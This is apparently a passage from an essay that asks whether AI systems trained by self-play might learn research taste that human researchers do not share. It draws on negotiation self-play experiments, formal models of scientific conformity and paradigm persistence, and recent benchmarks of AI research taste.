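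Self-play could in principle erode this knowledge, as it did with the imitation network in Hanabi. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this with a negotiation game. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls, and each knows only their own values for the items. They talk, then each privately submits a claim, and both get nothing unless the claims are compatible. In the cooperative version both players receive the sum of their points, and in the semi-competitive version each keeps their own.

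Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an older language model, as follows.

1. The model plays 500 games with a copy of itself.
2. The program keeps the dialogues of players who scored above average.
3. It trains the model further on those dialogues.
4. The new model plays the next 500 games, for up to ten rounds.

In the cooperative version, the average score with people rose from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6, about 2.5 times as high. In the semi-competitive version, it rose from 0.8 to 4.9, about six times as high. Liao and colleagues note that this contradicts the usual view that self-play doesn't work for cooperation with people.

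However, the untrained model reached an agreement with its copy in only 6.8% of games, and it often broke the rules or invented items. The next table compares the model before and after ten rounds. A deal is efficient if neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

| | With a copy | With people |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative: agreements** | 6.8% → 91.0% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| **Cooperative: efficient deals** | 5.8% → 89.6% | 16.3% → 38.0% |
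| **Semi-competitive: agreements** | 6.8% → 96.4% | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| **Semi-competitive: efficient deals** | 2.2% → 46.0% | 8.9% → 49.0% |

Most of the improvement came from completing more games. In semi-competitive games with people, scores rose over the rounds of training, but this trend disappeared when Liao and colleagues counted only games that ended in agreement. Self-play had taught the model to follow the rules and keep track of the items, but there is little sign that it became a better negotiator.

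The model still wrote readable English after ten rounds of self-play, whereas earlier programs that learned to negotiate this way had drifted away from it. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for the model to adapt to its copies, or that better language models resist this drift. They also suggest that a model that has learned from many writers can act like a varied population of partners. The training method may have helped too, because it only makes the model more likely to repeat dialogues it has already produced, and those began as ordinary English.

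Some of their other results fit the first explanation. They also used self-play to train models that had already learned the game from example dialogues, so it had less basic incompetence to fix. In one semi-competitive series, the average score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds and then fell to 3.6 in the third, while the score with a copy hardly changed in that third round, from 5.8 to 5.6. One bad round may be chance, but drift would also lower the score with people while leaving the score with copies steady.

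Results were worst in the strictly competitive version, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The models learned to reach agreements with their copies but did no better against GPT-4, a stronger language model. The minimax theorem's guarantee holds only for a player close to equilibrium, and these models presumably weren't.

In the cooperative version, the trained model still did much better with copies of itself than with people. This gap is harder to attribute to incompetence, since the model completed 91% of games with a copy. The gap was partly due to mistakes by people, who sometimes didn't read very long messages to the end. The model's cooperative dialogues had grown much longer during self-play. A copy processes all of a long message, so self-play didn't train the model to be brief.

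## Is research a game with shared conventions?

Like the negotiating programs' messages, a research paper achieves little if people don't read it. The argument that self-play could go wrong in research, as it did in Diplomacy and Hanabi, has three premises:

1. A result is worth more if other researchers can use it, trust it and build on it.
2. Researchers judge these things partly by convention. They share ideas about which problems matter and how much evidence is enough.
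3. More than one set of such conventions could sustain itself, just as drivers can all keep left or all keep right.

Suppose an AI system learns what is worth doing only from its own judgements or those of its copies. If the premises are true, nothing in its training shows it which conventions human researchers follow. It may learn a taste that only its copies share.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) separates strategic taste, or picking a mountain to climb, from tactical taste, or choosing a way up. The argument here is mostly about strategic taste, because researchers can find out whether an approach works without asking anyone's opinion.

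### Agreement isn't always convention

The first premise comes close to describing what mathematicians do. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994, "What we are producing is human understanding." The premise is weaker in medicine, because a vaccine protects people who have never heard of the paper behind it.

Some evidence suggests that researchers share standards, but that these are hard to detect. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. At first, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only an estimated 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among judgements they felt strongly confident about after the discussion, agreement between researchers from different pairs rose to 68%. These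 researchers hadn't discussed the proposals together, so they can't simply have persuaded each other. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread a proposal.

But people can agree without any convention. Two drivers will both stop at a collapsed bridge without a rule telling them to. By Lewis's definition, a practice is a convention only if there is an alternative that people would have followed if the others had. Nobody can rerun the history of science with different standards to see whether they would have lasted, so much of the work on this question uses formal models.

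### When scientists follow each other

Brock and Durlauf (1999), in *A formal model of theory choice in science*, asked whether the wish to agree with colleagues can lead a community to the worse of two theories. In their model, each scientist weighs the evidence, a personal judgement that varies at random, and what the other scientists think. Let $m$ be the share of scientists who choose the better theory minus the share who choose the worse one, so that it runs from $-1$ to 1. The community is in a steady state when

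$$m = \tanh(h + Jm).$$

Here $h$ is how strongly the evidence favours the better theory, and $J$ is how much scientists want to agree with each other. Both are measured relative to how widely personal judgements vary. The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from $-1$ to 1.

If $J$ is below 1, there is only one steady state, and the majority follows the evidence. If $J$ is above 1 and the evidence is weak, there are two stable steady states, one with a majority for each theory.

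With $J = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, scientists who ignored each other would choose the better theory 55% of the time. If they also want to agree, 98% of the community ends up on the better theory when more than about 45% start there, and only 3% when fewer do.

If evidence for the better theory builds up while the community is stuck on the worse one, the worse theory keeps its majority until $h$ reaches about 0.53, when the evidence would convince 74% of scientists judging alone. The bad steady state then disappears, and the better theory's share jumps from about 15% to 99%. Brock and Durlauf offer this as an explanation of how long disagreement in a science can give way to sudden consensus.

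In this model, conformity lowers the better theory's share from 55% to 3% in one steady state but raises it to 98% in the other.

Brock and Durlauf also consider two schools of thought. If members of each school care only about agreeing with their own side, the schools can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, much like the two training runs of the driving program. Contact between the schools makes such a split harder to sustain. With evenly balanced evidence and a total weight $J$ of 2, their equations allow a stable split only if each school gives the other at most a little under a fifth of that weight. An AI system trained only with its copies is like a school that gives human researchers no weight.

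Variety in personal judgements also helps, because it makes $J$ smaller by comparison, and the bad steady state can't exist when this relative value is below 1. Human researchers differ a good deal in their judgements, but copies of a single program probably differ less, which would make them more likely to get stuck.

A community may also fail to discover that it is wrong. In one extension, evidence for a theory accumulates faster when more scientists accept it, so a theory that few people work on stays poorly supported.

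These results show what could happen but don't establish how often it does. Brock and Durlauf assume that all theories can be ranked on one scale, and they don't fit the model to data. They also take the two theories as given, whereas much of research taste lies in deciding which questions to ask.

### How a worse paradigm survives

Scientists change their minds in Brock and Durlauf's model, but Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, assume that they never do. In their model, a paradigm (a general framework for research) wins when more of its followers get permanent jobs.

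One of two paradigms describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Tenured scientists train students in their own paradigm, and a randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure. Because research quality is a noisy guide, an unbiased evaluator would mistakenly reject a candidate from the better paradigm with probability $a$ and mistakenly accept one from the worse paradigm with probability $b$.

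Evaluators also favour their own side by a factor $\varepsilon$. A scientist from the better paradigm, for example, rejects candidates from the same paradigm with probability $(1-\varepsilon)a$, and a scientist from the worse paradigm rejects those candidates with probability $(1+\varepsilon)a$. If $s$ is the better paradigm's share of tenured scientists, its candidates' chance of tenure exceeds that of the other candidates by

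$$G(s) = 1 - (1+\varepsilon)(a+b) + 2\varepsilon(a+b)s.$$

The better paradigm gains ground when $G$ is positive and loses ground when it is negative. Setting $G$ to zero gives the threshold

$$s^* = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \frac{1-(a+b)}{\varepsilon(a+b)}\right].$$

Suppose unbiased evaluators would give tenure to 60% of candidates from the better paradigm and 50% from the worse, so that $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$. With a bias of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the threshold is about 22%, so the better paradigm dies out if a smaller share of tenured scientists start in it. When nearly all the evaluators belong to the worse paradigm, they accept about 52% of candidates from the better one and 60% from their own, even though both sides are equally biased.

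The threshold disappears, and the better paradigm wins from any starting point, if the bias falls below about 0.11 or if evaluators can reject 57% of the worse paradigm's candidates instead of 50%. Akerlof and Michaillat call this rejection rate the power of a science, by analogy with the power of a statistical test.

They give historical examples of low power. In 1543, Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, but few astronomers accepted it for almost a century. Acceptance spread quickly after Galileo's telescopes showed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus, which were hard to reconcile with the old Earth-centred theory.

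In medicine, the evidence existed but doctors didn't use it. In the 1830s, the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of the disease had a 76% higher death rate than patients bled later. A leading textbook still recommended some bloodletting in 1942.

Akerlof and Michaillat chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. In each case one paradigm was clearly better, which makes the cases more like the stag hunt than the choice between left and right. Still, both models support the third premise where evidence is weak or people don't act on it, because rival standards can then sustain themselves. Strong evidence removes the inferior standard.

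### Referees that don't depend on the partner

Some of the strongest evidence in any field comes from a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Suppose two laboratories separately train programs to prove theorems. A proof that passes the checker in one laboratory will also pass in the other. So for correctness, there is no gap between self-play and cross-play, and a program can practise against the checker without learning anything about human mathematicians.

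A proof checker can't test whether the theorem was worth proving, whether anyone will learn from the proof, or whether the formal statement expresses what people meant by the original problem.

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners raised these concerns in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in KIberblick, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, 2026).

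The Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) summarises the Fields medallists' reasoning in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). Solving a famous problem usually meant somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists think an AI system's ideas, even correct and original ones, can't come alive unless mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject.

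A solved problem used to be good evidence of new understanding. An AI system trained to solve problems may weaken that link, because it could become excellent at finding proofs without being especially likely to find ones that people can use.

Experiments can also be used to judge research. TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, contains eight AI research tasks, such as training a language model or predicting human preferences. The program under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries them out. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The final score is based on test data that the program under test hasn't seen, so nobody's opinion of the work affects it.

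Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts, typically needing less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The margin of error is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because results differ greatly between tasks. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

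AI systems can therefore learn at least one part of research taste to a very high level, and the test of that part doesn't depend on human conventions. Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems in advance and say they don't measure the ability to choose problems worth solving. The methods were also mostly familiar. A language model that classified 540 of the submissions found none with a truly new component, though it found none among the experts' submissions either.

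The benchmark also shows that some scientific norms aren't arbitrary. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Repeating an experiment before believing the result isn't just a professional custom, because an improvement that was only luck is likely to vanish on new data, whatever researchers believe.

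In a variation on four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that they would be scored but not how the score was calculated. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison disadvantages the models because the experts had known the scoring rule. Both models had to guess what the hidden test measured, and in almost every run they built their own tests. This somewhat resembles guessing a stranger's standards, except that the hidden test was fixed and anyone could in principle have worked it out.

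Models did much worse when the referees were people. For their final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which human researchers had clear preferences. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most models did little better than chance, including Opus 5, which had roughly matched the experts on the four TasteVal tasks when it knew how the scoring worked.

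We would expect that contrast if choosing research depends on shared standards that models don't learn from a test score. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and the margin of error on each model's agreement is about 10 percentage points. Baig and colleagues also found signs of a simpler problem, that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question that prompted it. When the two proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 agreed with people 69% of the time. According to a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, it is uncertain how well taste learned on checkable problems will carry over to problems that can't be checked.

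### Training on what the community values

If human conventions matter, one remedy is to learn them from records of what researchers have valued, as the anchored Diplomacy agents learned from human games. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the record in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*.

1. They collected 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and formed about 720,000 pairs. The papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but one had many more citations.
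2. A language model read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasoned about them, and predicted which had more citations. Training rewarded it when it was right.
3. They then used the trained model, called Scientific Judge, to train a second model to propose research ideas.

In the tests, the judge had to choose the right paper twice, once with the pair in each order, to be counted as correct. The table gives the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter version before and after training. For the two rows marked "computer science only", Tong and colleagues trained a separate version on computer science papers alone.

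| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Citations, papers up to 2024** | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| **Citations, papers from 2025** | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| **Citations in physics, trained on computer science only** | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| **Citations in mathematics, trained on computer science only** | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| **Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference** | 76.8% | 88.5% |
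| **Online attention** | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The model was fairly accurate even before this training, presumably because it had learned from ordinary text some of what researchers value. Training it to predict citations also improved its predictions of reviewers' scores, so it had learned more than who cites whom. The gains persisted when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same researcher or papers on very similar topics.

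It is less clear how much of this is specific to a field. In physics, training on computer science alone produced about two fifths of the gain from training on all fields, which would fit the idea that each field has some conventions of its own. But another model of about the same size did as well when trained on computer science alone (81.8% overall accuracy) as when trained on all fields (81.5%). Perhaps most of what the judge learns applies across academic fields, for example that a general method attracts more interest than a narrow one.

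A judge given only titles and abstracts cannot check whether the results are right. It predicts how researchers will receive a paper, which only partly reflects the paper's value.

The evidence that the second model's ideas improved is weaker still. In 81.5% of comparisons, three other language models judged its ideas to have more potential than those it produced before training, but nobody carried out the research. Because one language model was the teacher and others were the judges, this test resembles a self-play score more than a cross-play one, even though the original training data came from people.

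### Whose taste?

A community's taste is an average over people who often disagree. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of the same 2,000 research ideas from two people with research training and three language models. They trained a separate predictor on each rater's judgements, then tested every predictor on every rater. The next table shows how often a predictor put two ideas in the same order as the rater it was tested on, averaged by type of rater.

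| Whose preferences? | Predictor trained on the same rater | Predictor trained on another AI | Predictor trained on another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An AI rater's** | 87% | 84% | 65% |
| **A person's** | 78% | 57% | 75% |

This is the closest result so far to a cross-play test of research taste. The AI raters' preferences predicted each other well but predicted the two people's preferences badly. Each person's preferences predicted the other's almost as well as their own. The lowest score was 46%, for a predictor trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested on one of the people. The three models, each from a different company, seem to share a taste that differs from human researchers' taste, although all three learned from human writing.

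The design leaves other explanations open. The AI raters gave each idea seven separate scores, for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, while the people gave a single overall rating. Only the predictors trained on AI ratings received a summary of earlier research. Either difference could have made the AI raters look more alike and less like people. Two people are also a very small sample of human researchers.

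Gu and colleagues also trained a model for each rater to generate ideas. Raters preferred their own model's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older language model, in 36 of 60 comparisons, which is only slightly more than chance would often produce.

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Its method starts with a general model of which proposals are better, then adjusts it to each researcher using 15 of that researcher's choices. Two of the researchers made opposite choices about the same proposals, so no single ranking could fit both.

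Yet the general model did nearly as well as the adjusted one. On a scale where 1 is perfect and confident choices count for more, it scored 0.680 and the adjusted version 0.693. The adjusted version scored 0.644 when Fan and colleagues started from Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge instead. The researchers made only 70 test choices in total, too few for any of these gaps to mean much. The general model was also trained on the verdicts of several language models that were given information on how the research turned out, not on a survey of researchers.

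Disagreement among researchers may weaken the analogy. If there is no single human convention, an AI system can't fail simply by departing from it, and an unusual taste may find some supporters. In Brock and Durlauf's model, variety also keeps a community from getting stuck. But researchers who disagree about which idea is best may still share views about what counts as a contribution, just as Hanabi players can disagree about a move while following the same hint conventions.

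No published experiment appears to have tested the analogy directly. A direct test would involve training a system to choose what to research using only its own or its copies' judgements, and then checking whether human researchers could use what it produced. The systems in these studies had all learned from human writing first.

### Should AI systems learn human conventions?

Even if the analogy holds, human taste may not be the right thing to learn, because citations may partly reflect fashion. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers get few citations at first and become influential much later, and a judge trained on citation counts will tend to undervalue them. The judge's success with papers from 2025 doesn't show that it learned more than fashion, because those papers had little time to outlast one.

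Widespread use of such a judge could make the problem worse. If researchers used it to help choose their topics, the topics it favoured would attract more work and more citations. Later judges would learn from those citations, and their predictions would look increasingly accurate. Training on the community's feedback would then be close to self-play, because earlier judges would have shaped that feedback.

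Human standards may also be a poor equilibrium. A system trained to agree with doctors of the 1830s would have recommended bloodletting, and an anchor policy would have penalised it for stopping. Akerlof and Michaillat's model suggests that a better test helps such a field more than a few dissenters do. In the example above, dissenters needed 22% of the permanent jobs for the better paradigm to prevail, but it would have prevailed from any starting point if evaluators had rejected 57% of the worse paradigm's candidates. AI systems that run experiments cheaply could provide such tests without sharing anyone's taste, provided researchers act on the results.

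Research also gives strangers more chances to understand each other than Hanabi does. An agent in Hanabi has to act on a hint at once and can't ask what it meant. An AI system can explain why a result matters, answer questions and try again, and researchers can take years to judge the work. In the study by Baig and colleagues, discussion helped researchers reach more consistent judgements. A mismatch in taste might therefore delay acceptance of good work without preventing it. This is less reassuring if AI systems produce results faster than people can discuss them, which is one of the complaints in the medallists' declaration.

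Finally, AI systems may come to write, review and use most research. A human researcher could then be in the same position as the human-like SearchBot when it played alone against six DORAs. Akerlof and Michaillat's threshold approaches one half when the evidence doesn't distinguish between two paradigms, so the side with most of the evaluators eventually takes over. People would have to learn the AI systems' conventions or work on problems that only people cared about.

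Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less worried about this. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Nguyen points out that mathematicians' idea of a valid proof has changed before, from geometric constructions to computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for one person to absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take "a village of mathematicians", as interpreting some human work already does.

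Nguyen and the medallists agree that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but they disagree about how far the meaning of understanding can change. If understanding has to be something that people can learn, teach and use, then human readers set the standard, even if humans write few of the papers. But people value some research mainly for its effects. A new drug, for example, benefits patients whether or not anyone finds the research behind it interesting.
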